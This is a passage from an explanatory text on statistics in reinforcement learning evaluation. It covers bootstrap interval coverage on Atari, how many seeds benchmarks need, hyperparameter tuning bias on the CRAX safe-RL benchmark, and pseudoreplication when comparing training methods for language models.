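In the Atari experiment, with five runs per game, DrQ's lead over DER in median score had a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.21, and SPR's lead over DrQ had one from −0.09 to 0.18. The intervals show that either lead could be close to zero or as large as 0.18, so we learn very little about either from five runs. Yet the first lead would be significant in a test and the second would not, which suggests a sharp contrast between them. Deciding whether a lead of 0.18 matters requires a threshold for importance, which neither tests nor intervals provide.

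Many researchers still use the intervals as tests. *CIG (2026)*, which proposes an exploration method, describes the IQM with bootstrap intervals as the "community accepted way" to get statistically significant results. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) treats two methods as separated at the 5% level if their intervals don't overlap. That rule is stricter than a 5% test. For two equally precise estimates, the 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the difference reaches $2 \times 1.96/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.77$ times its standard error, which corresponds to $p \approx 0.006$. The rule rarely gives false positives if the intervals are accurate, but anyone who treats overlap as a tie will miss many real differences. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself, as Agarwal and colleagues advise.

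### Why pooling games helps the bootstrap

Colas and colleagues had warned against using the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs, whereas Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for 3 to 10 runs per task. Both had evidence, but they applied the bootstrap to different amounts of data. Colas and colleagues used the scores from a single task, while Agarwal and colleagues use the scores from all the tasks together, so ten runs on each of 26 games provide 260 scores.

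Agarwal and colleagues checked this with 200 runs of DER per game. They treated the result from all 200 as the true value, drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs, and counted how often the interval contained that value. For the mean score on a single game, coverage came close to 95% only with at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games it fell short even with 30. For scores pooled over all 26 games, 5 to 10 runs per game were enough, but three runs gave intervals that were too narrow.

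Pooling the games solves only part of the problem. The stratified bootstrap resamples each game separately, so its standard error is too small by the same factor, $\sqrt{(N-1)/N}$, for 26 games as for one. With a single game, the estimate of the spread is also very noisy, and a few unusually similar scores can produce an interval that is far too short. This noise largely averages out over 26 games. The table gives the approximate share of nominal 95% intervals that would contain the true mean if scores were normally distributed and equally variable on every game.

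| Runs per game | One game | 26 games pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | 85% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 50 | 94% | 95% |

With three scores, one resample in 27 consists of the lowest score three times, and another one in 27 consists of the highest score three times. Each share is more than 2.5%, so the interval always runs from the lowest score to the highest. It misses the true mean whenever all three scores fall on the same side of it. For a symmetric distribution, that happens a quarter of the time, which explains the 75%.

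By the same calculation, pooling 26 games lowers the bootstrap's false positive rate from the earlier 12% to about 8% with five runs per game. With three runs per game, the rate is about 11%. Researchers who can run only three could widen the interval by a factor of $\sqrt{3/2}$, or 22%, which removes most of the error. More resampling makes the calculation stable but doesn't correct the interval's width. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) calculates its Atari intervals from 50,000 resamples of three runs per game and describes the process as giving a "statistically rigorous" account of performance, but the intervals are still too narrow.

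Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that more runs were needed. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 simple tasks, treated those results as the truth, and drew 1,000 smaller datasets of each size from them. With every task weighted equally, the bootstrap intervals for mean performance became reliable only at 50 to 100 runs per task. This number is higher partly because they required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once. They corrected for 112 comparisons, so each interval depended on the extreme tails of the resampled values, where the bootstrap is least accurate. They also used the mean and fewer tasks. Both studies found that three runs are too few, but ten runs per game may not be enough on a suite much smaller or more erratic than Atari 100k.

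At 100 runs per task, the average interval in Jordan and colleagues' study was still about 0.15 wide, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. They conclude that rigorous benchmark comparisons often require too much computation, and that researchers should put more effort into experiments that explain why an algorithm works.

Coverage requires a true value for the interval to contain. Burushkina and Thomas (2026), in *Confidence Intervals for the Interquartile Mean*, observe that researchers generally treat the IQM as a summary of a sample, without saying which property of the underlying distribution it estimates, and they propose a definition. For the pooled Atari scores, a natural choice of true value is the mean of the middle half of all scores from unlimited runs of the 26 games, with each game weighted equally.

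### Only these games

The stratified bootstrap resamples runs but not games, so its interval covers what might happen if someone repeated the experiment with new seeds on the same 26 games. It leaves out the variation between tasks, which dominated the standard error in the earlier example of ten runs on each of ten tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games on the full Atari benchmark, the intervals became much wider.

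Castro, who helped write the 2021 paper, later compared deep Q-learning with Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games, using five runs per game and the recommended IQM and intervals. The ranking changed dramatically from one subset to another. Many papers test on a subset to save computing, and they choose different ones, so the choice of games can determine which algorithm ranks higher.

Software libraries also differ in whether they end an episode when the player loses a life or continue until the game is over. With five runs per setting, Castro found that this choice can change the performance of deep Q-learning considerably, much as Henderson and colleagues had found for different versions of TRPO. He now recommends that researchers pay less attention to aggregate scores and analyse results game by game. But an interval for one game needs far more runs than an interval for all 26, which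 is the problem that pooling had eased.

### How researchers use the measures now

The IQM has become a standard measure in reinforcement learning. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it on Atari 100k, where the new algorithm scores 0.96 and its predecessor BBF scores 0.84. The new algorithm beats BBF on only 15 of the 26 games, so readers still need the individual scores to see where the gain comes from. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) uses the IQM and optimality gap and finds that which algorithm looks best still depends on the measure, the datasets and the effort spent on tuning.

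*World Models* (2026), a survey of agents that learn to predict their environment, finds that many papers on such agents still report a mean or median without an interval.

Some researchers have followed the advice against yes-or-no verdicts with very few runs. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) has three runs per method in one of its comparisons. A one-sided permutation test on two groups of three can't give a p-value below 1/20, so the study uses effect sizes and intervals instead. But it calculates the intervals for differences in means by resampling each method's runs. With three runs per method on a single task, such an interval would exclude zero in roughly 18% of experiments even if the two algorithms were identical, whereas the permutation test keeps its stated error rate.

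*ANO (2026)* reports the more useful kind of interval, one for the difference between two algorithms. Its new algorithm has the highest IQM on Atari, and the 95% interval for its lead over the runner-up runs from −0.10 to 0.11. That interval is more informative than the paper's description of the gap as "statistically indistinguishable from zero", which a reader could take to mean that the two algorithms are equally good. It shows that either algorithm could be ahead by about 0.1, which is nearly as large as the new Atari 100k algorithm's lead over BBF.

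## Benchmark rankings when runs are cheap

Each of Agarwal and colleagues' 18,200 Atari runs took three to five hours. On a simulator that works entirely on a graphics processor, a run can take minutes, so researchers can choose the number of runs almost as freely as the reef modellers could. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind, on which PPO finished a 500-million-step run of a robot-arm task in 13 minutes.

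CRAX tests safe reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns rewards but also incurs costs, for example by touching a hazard. It must earn as much as it can while keeping the average cost per episode below 25. The benchmark has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. CRAX compares seven safe methods with ordinary PPO, which ignores the costs. The full evaluation took two weeks on one GPU, and CRAX estimates that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium, an older simulator.

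### Twenty seeds on eight tasks

To find out how many seeds they needed, Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task. They expressed the half-width of each 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean, then averaged these percentages across methods and across reward and cost. The average was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. They judged that further seeds add little on most tasks, and used ten for their main results.

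Most of this narrowing comes from the formula for the interval and would look similar on any benchmark. With few runs, the t-distribution makes the interval much wider. For normally distributed scores, the half-width averages 2.20 standard deviations with three runs and 1.17 with five, so an interval of 22% at five seeds should be about 41% at three, almost exactly what the team found. The same calculation gives 13% at ten seeds and 9% at twenty. Whether that gain is small depends on the differences a researcher wants to detect. An interval of 22% at five seeds implies a standard deviation of about 19% of the mean, and detecting a 15% difference between two such methods with 80% power takes about 25 runs of each.

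On the hardest tasks, the interval stayed near 30% of the mean. The paper's main text gives this figure for 20 seeds, but an appendix gives it for ten. If 20 is correct, the standard deviation between runs is about 64% of the mean, and narrowing the interval to 5% would take roughly 630 runs. The interval is wide partly because some means are small. On Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to walk without using certain legs, one method averaged a reward of only 0.4, so even a tiny spread is a large percentage.

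On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. If scores followed a bell curve, this would happen to a single method about one time in 30. It happened on two of eight tasks, in figures averaged over eight methods, which suggests that the scores are not bell-shaped. The team reports that agents occasionally fail to learn anything useful, and three runs can easily include no such failure.

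### One setting on Point Push

In Point Push, the agent pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. With ten seeds, FOCOPS had the highest average reward, 64 points, of the methods that kept the cost below 25. PPOLag, a version of PPO that learns how heavily to penalize costs, averaged 27.

The team then varied the settings of four methods one at a time, with three seeds and 300 million steps per setting. The other two were PPOPID, which adjusts the same penalty with a controller, and P3O, which raises the penalty whenever the agent exceeds its cost limit. All except FOCOPS use PPO's clip setting, $\epsilon$, which limits how far one update can change the policy. PPO maximizes the average of

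$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)},$$

where $r$ compares the new and old probabilities of an action and $A$ estimates how much better that action was than the policy's average. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, PPO gains nothing from making a good action more than 30% likelier in one update. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 10%.

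| Setting on Point Push | PPOLag | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 25 | 31 | 34 | 50 |
| Clip 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 81 | 81 | 82 | not applicable |
| Learning rate five times lower | 10 | 9 | 21 | 50 |
| Learning rate twice as high | 51 | 58 | 60 | 48 |
| No bonus for varied actions | 5 | 4 | 10 | 54 |
| Bonus four times as large | 70 | 70 | 75 | 29 |

Lowering the clip setting moved all three PPO-based methods past FOCOPS. The settings in the last four rows are just as much of a problem for the ranking, because all four methods use them. Even when every method gets the same value, FOCOPS comes first or last depending on that value. The default values came from Brax, an earlier simulator, where researchers had tuned them for walking robots with no safety limit.

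More seeds would not have revealed any of this. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 20 points for both methods. FOCOPS's 38-point lead over PPOLag then gives $t \approx 4.2$ with ten runs of each and $t \approx 42$ with a thousand. Both tests correctly show that FOCOPS beats PPOLag at the default settings, but a reader choosing a method for Point Push would become more confident in the wrong answer with more seeds.

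Three seeds per setting are too few to trust individual entries. At the default settings and 500 million steps, P3O averaged 31 on Reacher Reach over three seeds in one experiment and 99 over ten seeds in another. The effect of the clip setting is more believable because it appeared in three methods and an intermediate value of 0.2 gave 67 to 75 points.

FOCOPS isn't necessarily the worse method. When the team changed a setting that limits FOCOPS's updates, its reward rose from 53 to 71 after 500 million steps. That is ten points below PPOLag's 81, and with three runs each and the same assumed spread, the standard error of the gap is about 16 points. Only PPOLag's 81 also met the safety limit, with a cost of 24.9, while PPOPID and P3O had costs of 25.1 and 25.9. The team treats this limit as absolute when ranking methods, so on Point Goal it placed PPOLag, with 34 points and a cost of 24.9,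 above FOCOPS, with 37 points and a cost of 25.1.

The main results still use a clip setting of 0.3, and FOCOPS took six first places across the benchmark, three of them on the three levels of Point Push. The team included ordinary PPO to show roughly what an agent can earn when it ignores safety, but it averaged only 65 on the easiest level. The tuned safe methods earned more, so the default settings probably lowered PPO's reward too.

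### Variation that seeds leave out

Tuning matters this much in other benchmarks too. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* covers agents that learn from fixed recordings of behavior. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% after the researchers removed outlying settings. This share depends on how wide a range of settings they tried, since a range with many bad values will always produce a large spread. Among the best quarter of settings, the choice of setting mattered about as much as the seed. Extra seeds are therefore useful after tuning, but not as a substitute for it.

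Settling a ranking also takes more tuning than finding a good score. On robot-control datasets, the researchers got most of the improvement from the first 25 to 50 settings they tried for each algorithm, but the order of the algorithms kept changing after that.

Other choices belong to the task and stay the same for every seed. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, programmers often end an episode after 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues found that one algorithm scored much better and varied much less with this limit than with a limit of 10,000 steps, because the short limit caps how badly a stuck agent can score. Castro shows that performance on Atari changes considerably with how many recent screen images the agent sees at once and how many frames each action lasts. The length of training can also change the ranking. Running a thousand seeds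 with one value of each choice measures performance precisely for that combination only, and different codebases often fix these values without the researcher noticing.

### Choosing and scoring on the same runs

Tuning introduces the same bias as SUNRISE's choice of the best of eight configurations. A researcher who reports the average of the best-scoring setting usually overstates the algorithm's performance. If $\bar{G}_h$ is the average score observed with setting $h$, then

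$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_h \bar{G}_h\Big] \ \ge\ \max_h \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{G}_h\big].$$

The left side is what the researcher reports on average, and the right side is the true mean of the best setting. Patterson and colleagues simulated 1,000 such experiments with deep Q-learning on Mountain Car, and about 96% of them overstated the score.

Extra runs can reduce this problem or make it worse, depending on whether they go to more runs per setting or to more settings. Suppose a researcher has 300 runs and every setting is equally good. With ten settings and 30 runs each, the best average will be about 0.28 standard deviations too high. With a hundred settings and three runs each, it will be 1.45 too high. The CRAX experiment tried 11 settings, each either shared by all four methods or specific to PPO. With three runs each and a spread of 20 points, luck alone would put the best of 11 equal settings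 about 18 points too high. That is a third of the jump on Point Push, so the 81 points may be somewhat inflated, but luck can't account for the whole improvement.

The usual remedy is to choose a setting in one set of runs and then score it on fresh seeds. This gives an unbiased score for the chosen setting, but Patterson and colleagues point out that it ignores the uncertainty in the choice, since another sweep might have picked a different setting. The second set of runs can therefore give a narrow interval around the score of a setting that isn't the best.

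They suggest resampling the runs of every setting, picking the best average, and repeating this many times to see how much the tuned score varies. This takes little compute, but the procedure in their main text doesn't remove the bias, because the resampled maxima average at least as high as the original maximum, by the inequality above. Scoring each winner only on runs that its resample left out would help.

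A fair comparison also requires the same tuning effort for every algorithm. The designers of a new algorithm have often spent months on it and know far less about its rivals. Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of settings for each, and they re-examined a well-known comparison to show the effect of unequal tuning. The paper that introduced SAC reported a clear advantage over DDPG on Half-Cheetah, using five runs. When Patterson and colleagues used 30 runs and the settings the paper described, SAC scored lower than published. It matched the published average once they added 10,000 random actions at the start of training, a step they found in example code but not in the paper.

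They then gave DDPG settings that other researchers had tuned for Half-Cheetah and a different kind of exploration noise. Without the random actions at the start, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. The original paper doesn't give DDPG's exact configuration, and a possible software bug may also have put DDPG at a disadvantage. The new experiment therefore can't establish why the published gap was so large, but it makes poor tuning of DDPG a likely contributor.

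### When 30 runs are too few

A researcher can miss a carefully tuned agent's rare failures even with many more than five runs. Deep Q-learning fails in 5% of runs on PuddleWorld, so a sample of 30 runs has about a 21% chance of containing no failures. If the failure rate were 1%, that chance would be 74%. Patterson and colleagues warn that heavily skewed scores can require more than 30 runs.

The mean return may also be one that hardly any agent gets. In 1,000 training runs of deep Q-learning on Mountain Car, the returns had a large peak near −450 and a smaller one near −250, with the average between them at about −425.

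For such distributions, they recommend tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that contains a stated share of the scores of all the agents an algorithm would produce. These intervals don't require any assumption about the shape of the distribution. With 46 runs, for example, a researcher can be 95% confident that at least 90% of future agents will score between the lowest and highest scores observed. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, this range does not shrink toward zero width with more runs.

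Short runs make it practical to compare how often algorithms fail. Distinguishing a failure rate of 5% from one of 2% with 80% power takes about 590 runs of each algorithm. At 13 minutes per run, that is five or six days per algorithm on one graphics processor. Someone who will deploy a single trained agent may care more about a difference in failure rates than about a small gap between averages.

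### Why finding the best algorithm takes so many seeds

Jordan and colleagues conclude that reliably finding the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds per algorithm on each task. They drew datasets of 10 to 1,000 seeds from a much larger set of runs and, for each dataset, counted how many algorithms had an interval that overlapped the leader's. The experiment had identified a winner when no other algorithm's interval overlapped the leader's.

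Another experiment used two groups of three algorithms, one with clearly different average scores and one with similar scores. The similar group needed many more seeds, as the sample-size formula predicts, because the number required depends on the gap between the best algorithm and the runner-up. Removing weak algorithms hardly helps if those two remain. Adding tasks does help, because the aggregate score then averages over more runs.

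Jordan and colleagues' comparison needs many runs partly because of how they defined a winner. They required that two intervals not overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference, and they widened every interval to allow for 112 comparisons. The gap between two equally precise averages must then reach about five standard errors, compared with about two in an ordinary test. The table shows the effect on the number of runs per algorithm, totaled across tasks, assuming normally distributed scores and 80% power.

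| Gap between the top two, in standard deviations | Ordinary test of the difference | Separate intervals, corrected for 112 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | 67 |
| 0.3 | 174 | about 750 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 | about 6,700 |

The choice of weights can increase the number of seeds needed. An algorithm may rank first only because the benchmark gives a lot of weight to the tasks it does well on. To prevent this, one of their methods treats the weighting as a game in which an opponent picks the worst weights for the algorithms. The weights then depend on the scores, so they are uncertain too. With 100 seeds, the average interval was about 0.18 wide, compared with 0.15 for equal weights. They estimate that this method could need 1,000 seeds or more unless one algorithm is best on every task.

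Fast simulation makes it possible to run that many seeds for two algorithms on one task, but not for a whole benchmark. On one graphics processor, the CRAX evaluation takes two weeks with ten seeds and would take nearly four years with 1,000.

However, the comparisons that need the most runs are usually those in which a mistake matters least. If two algorithms differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, choosing the worse one lowers average performance by only that amount. A laboratory that combines many small improvements has reason to care about gaps of that size, but most people choosing an algorithm do not. They need to avoid the clearly worse ones, which takes far fewer runs. The result is a strong argument against declaring a single winner among close competitors, but a weaker one against benchmarks in general.

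### Testing why an algorithm works

Jordan and colleagues would prefer more "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. They surveyed 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Of these, 91% compared methods on benchmarks, and 35% contained an experiment designed to explain an algorithm's behavior.

Their own examples test two exploration methods in a small grid of four rooms, where an agent can collect a reward of 5 ten steps from the start or a reward of 10 seventeen steps away. One method adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{\eta}$ for an action the agent has tried $\eta$ times in the same place, so unfamiliar actions earn more reward. The other starts episodes in places the agent has rarely visited. They ran each condition 100 times and measured how good the learned behavior was from every square, not just from the usual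 start.

The restart method improved behavior across more of the grid. With a small bonus, agents tended to settle for the nearby reward, and with a very large one, they practically ignored the rewards until the bonus had faded. A benchmark score for a single value of $\beta$ would not have shown this. No method came close to the best possible behavior across the whole grid, which the researchers had not expected.

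Such experiments can need fewer runs because researchers can choose questions with large effects. For example, if runs on Point Push vary by 20 points, detecting a 50-point effect of the clip setting takes about three runs per setting. The sweep also suggests that this effect occurs because the default setting allowed updates that were too large. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring how far each update moves the policy.

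But significance tests cause problems in scientific testing too. Jordan and colleagues also tested whether a larger exploration bonus makes agents explore more, and whether agents that start in rarely visited places spend more time far from the usual start. Both answers were likely in advance because of how the methods are designed, so White and colleagues' objection applies here too. The useful findings were how large the effects were and where the methods still fell short. An explanation that holds in a four-room grid may also fail for a robot with a neural network.

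### What benchmarks are still good for

The best argument for benchmarks is that a correct explanation can still be a poor guide to overall performance. For example, researchers had tested exploration bonuses mainly on Atari games where exploration is especially hard. Patterson and colleagues cite a later study which found that, across the whole Atari suite, taking a random action now and then worked better than bonuses based on visit counts, which experiments on the hard games alone had not shown.

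Castro agrees with Jordan and colleagues that researchers should aim to understand algorithms, but considers benchmarks a tool for doing so. Many reviewers know the Atari games well enough to notice an odd result. Professional designers made the games for people to enjoy, so no researcher built them to suit a particular algorithm. Jordan and colleagues also want benchmarks, as a check that an idea works outside a controlled experiment.

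Large suites also give steadier rankings. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* drew random subsets from 57 robot-control datasets and checked whether the overall winner still came first. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both of the study's measures in about 25% of subsets of ten datasets, 15% of subsets of 20 and 10% of subsets of 25. But a search through 8,000 subsets also turned up three, of 10 to 12 datasets each, that had different winners. Larger suites reduce the risk that an unlucky choice of tasks changes the winner, but preventing researchers from picking tasks that favor one algorithm requires choosing the tasks in advance.

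A fast simulator makes it practical to tune every method before ranking it. Trying 25 settings with three runs each and then scoring the best on 20 fresh seeds takes 95 runs for each method on each task. Doing this for all eight methods on the easiest level of all eight CRAX tasks takes 6,080 runs, or about six weeks on one graphics processor. Based on the team's estimate for Safety-Gymnasium, the same work would take about three years there.

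## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers can repeat a training run hundreds of times on a fast robot simulator, but they rarely can with language models, because even a small experiment takes hours per run and the largest take weeks on many graphics processors. Papers usually report one run of each method, or three. Testing takes little compute by comparison, since a trained model can answer thousands of questions without further training, so a paper can contain a huge number of test results from very few runs.

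Reinforcement learning for language models starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program scores them, for instance by checking the final number or running the code. Training makes the better answers more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares each answer's score with the average score for the same problem. The seed usually sets the order of the training problems and the random choices in the model's answers, but every run starts from the same pretrained model.

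### A hundred runs for two points

Verma (2026), whose handbook *What Broke & Why* uses the planning formula given earlier, calculates that showing a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 99 runs of each method. A gain of 3 points takes 44 runs and a gain of 5 points takes 16. Solving the formula for the standard deviation between runs gives

$$\sigma = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{n}{15.7}}, \qquad 5\sqrt{\frac{16}{15.7}} \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{99}{15.7}} \approx 5 \text{ points},$$

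which is the value Verma reports. A 2-point gain is then less than half a standard deviation. One caption in the handbook describes a 5-point gain as already defensible with three seeds, but the table itself rates that combination as only "suggestive". The table is right, because with three runs of each method and a 5-point spread, a t-test would detect a true 5-point gain only about 16% of the time.

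Few laboratories would have the computing time for 99 runs. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a fairly small model (8 billion parameters), and each run took two to three hours. Running two methods 99 times each would have taken 400 to 600 hours.

The 5-point spread comes from one project, and other recent measurements vary widely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a 7.7-point range in accuracy across three seeds of one fine-tuned model, larger than the effect of any change it tested to the data or training recipe. Three draws from a normal distribution span about 1.7 standard deviations on average, so that range suggests a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. But the same three models all reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at nearly the same length, so the spread in accuracy cannot be used to estimate the spread in other measures.

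Several studies report much less variation. In *MLToolBench* (2026), a study of agents trained to do machine-learning work, success rates had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points over three runs. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points for an average over six mathematics benchmarks, but averaging cancels out some of the luck on individual benchmarks. In *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models trained to find items on a computer screen, three runs of the best model were within 0.9 points of each other on every test. If the true standard deviation is 1 point, detecting a 2-point gain takes about six runs of each method instead of 99.

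But three runs are a poor basis for that assumption. For normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half to more than six times the estimate. A team that estimates a standard deviation of 1 point from three runs can't rule out Verma's 5 points.

Reducing the spread across runs can take less computing than adding runs. When Verma stored model weights in 4 bits instead of 16, the standard deviation fell to about a third, which cut the number of runs needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. The smaller spread doesn't make the 4-bit version better. Verma had earlier claimed, based on a single seed, that it matched the 16-bit version in quality, but later retracted the claim.

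### Checkpoints from the same run

Researchers save many checkpoints during a run, and it is tempting to use the variation between them as the $\sigma$ in the formula. To see why this fails, write the score of checkpoint $c$ in run $i$, late in training when the average has levelled off, as

$$x_{ic} = \mu + a_i + w_{ic}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the method's average, $a_i$ is the chance deviation of run $i$ from that average, and $w_{ic}$ is the additional fluctuation at checkpoint $c$. All checkpoints of a run share the same $a_i$, so the differences between them measure only the fluctuation. A run could settle 5 points below the method's average and still have a smooth learning curve. Verma's handbook therefore allows only the standard deviation between seeds in the formula.

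Averaging over checkpoints is still useful for comparing two particular runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares two training runs that began from the same model, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With one answer per problem, the difference was 1.7 standard errors ($p \approx 0.09$). Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints removed much of the noise in the answers and raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors ($p \approx 0.0005$). This is good evidence that one run produced better models than the other. If the two runs had used different training methods, the result would be weak evidence about which method is better, because there would be only one run of each.

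### Thousands of answers from one run

The same problem, called pseudoreplication, arises whenever a test's sample size is the number of answers but the claim is about training methods. It also produced the tiny p-value in Henderson and colleagues' comparison of TRPO with itself.

Suppose two equally good training methods each produce models that answer 60% of questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs. A researcher trains one model with each method, tests each model on its own random sample of questions, and compares the two percentages with a standard significance test. The table shows how often the result would be significant.

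| Questions per model | Standard error used by the test | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 points | 7% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 64% |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | 88% |

These results are correct about the two models, since one really is slightly better and a larger test detects this more reliably. They become false positives when the researcher reports that one *method* is better. The error rate rises with the number of questions, just as the p-value in the reef model fell with the number of simulations, although here the null hypothesis about the methods is true.

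For $n$ runs with $m$ separate questions each, the variance of a method's average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between answers within a run. More questions shrink only the second term. In the example, $\sigma_b$ is 2 points and $\sigma_w$ is about 49 points, because each answer is either right or wrong. One run with 10,000 questions gives a standard error of 2.06 points, and no number of questions could bring it below 2. Ten runs with 1,000 questions each use the same number of answers and give a standard error of 0.8.

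Mendi and Bent encountered this with real models. They trained a model to reason in writing and then decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, they cut the reasoning off halfway in one condition and replaced all of it with neutral filler of the same length in the other. If the filler changes more decisions than the cut does, the remaining half must have influenced the model. They measured this difference for three runs with the same reward, which depended only on correct decisions.

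The gaps in the three runs were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was significant in a test on the individual decisions, with p-values of 0.020, 0.0015 and 0.00000025. If the researchers had done only the second run, they could have reported strong evidence for the opposite of what the third run showed.

Mendi and Bent also trained three models with an extra reward for depending on the reasoning, and these had gaps of +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The average gap is higher than with the ordinary reward, but Welch's test on the two sets of three runs gives $p \approx 0.4$. They concluded that the training run is the right unit for comparing rewards, and treated the two rewards as indistinguishable.

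A single run can also mislead less dramatically. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a modified GRPO with the original on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. In the main run, the new method led by 1.0 point on the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, but with two other seeds it trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points. It led more consistently on the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, by 4.4, 3.4 and 2.3 points.

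A significance test on models' answers can misjudge training methods, and how badly depends on the benchmark. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. The test found significant differences more often than its stated error rate allows on Natural Questions, a factual question-answering benchmark, and less often on HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of a text. Wang points out that the random choices made while answering affect each question separately, whereas a training seed can change many answers together. A researcher would have to train a new model for every question to make the effects of the training seed independent between questions.

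### Resampling three seeds

Some researchers allow for both kinds of variation with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the runs and then the test items within each chosen run. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, use it to evaluate FACTOR, a method that works out how much each action in a long task contributed to the result. They compared FACTOR with an earlier method, SERL, in three text-based environments: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). They trained both methods with the same three seeds in each environment.

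Ma and colleagues calculate 95% intervals for FACTOR's average lead from 10,000 resamples. Each resample draws three seeds with replacement, then draws test items for each seed. All three intervals exclude zero. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds make the coverage only approximate, but this understates the problem.

Three seeds allow only ten distinct resamples if order doesn't matter, so drawing 10,000 resamples repeats the same ten. If FACTOR leads on every seed, its average lead is positive in all ten. Resampling only the seeds therefore always gives an interval that excludes zero, however small or erratic the leads are.

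If the true difference is zero and positive and negative differences are equally likely, the differences from three seeds all have the same sign a quarter of the time. Resampling three seeds therefore gives false positives 25% of the time instead of 5%. The bootstrap interval for three runs on a single Atari game misses the true mean equally often, for the same reason. Resampling the test items as well widens the interval and lowers this rate, but this helps less as the test set grows.

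Ma and colleagues also published the score of every run, so a reader can calculate an ordinary t-interval from the three leads.

| Environment | FACTOR's lead on each seed, in points | Hierarchical bootstrap | t-interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 2.20, 2.96, 1.44 | 0.8 to 3.8 | 0.3 to 4.1 |
| WebShop | 2.40, 3.43, 1.37 | 0.9 to 4.2 | −0.2 to 5.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 4.30, 4.60, 3.70 | 2.2 to 6.4 | 3.1 to 5.3 |

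On WebShop, the t-interval includes zero ($p \approx 0.056$). A test on the 1,000 shopping instructions for one seed gives $p = 0.005$, but Ma and colleagues label it as descriptive because it compares only two trained agents. On ScienceWorld, the t-interval is narrower than the bootstrap interval because the three leads are very similar and the t-interval does not account for variation in the choice of test items.

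The bootstrap probably understates that allowance. It draws test items separately for each seed, although every run used the same items. If a few of ALFWorld's 134 games happen to suit FACTOR, they help it in all three runs, but the separate draws partly average out this shared luck. Using the same draw of games for all three seeds would avoid the error.

Ma and colleagues consider the consistent direction of the results their strongest evidence. FACTOR led in all nine comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, all nine would favor the same method by chance once in 256 experiments. But they don't seem to be independent, because seed 43 gave the largest lead in all three environments and seed 1337 the smallest. If the leads rose and fell completely together, nine comparisons would be no better evidence than three. However, FACTOR also led on every seed with two other base models, which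 makes 27 leads out of 27. That is more convincing than any of the bootstrap intervals, even if the size of the gain on WebShop remains uncertain.

With three seeds, testing the three differences directly is simpler. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) does this for a method that led by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points on an average of 14 benchmarks. A paired t-test gives $p = 0.012$ and a 95% confidence interval from 1.64 to 4.65 points. The test is demanding, since the average lead must be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the three differences to be significant at the 5% level. It also assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which cannot be checked with three values.

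### When the tasks are the sample

Many comparisons of language models are between finished models rather than training methods. Someone choosing between two finished models wants to know which one does the work better, so the results of other possible training runs are irrelevant. What a researcher should count therefore depends on whether the claim is about the models or the methods used to train them.

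| Claim | What to count |
|---|---|
| This model beats that one on exactly these tasks | Attempts at each task |
| This model beats that one on tasks of this kind | Tasks |
| This training method beats that one on exactly these tasks | Runs |
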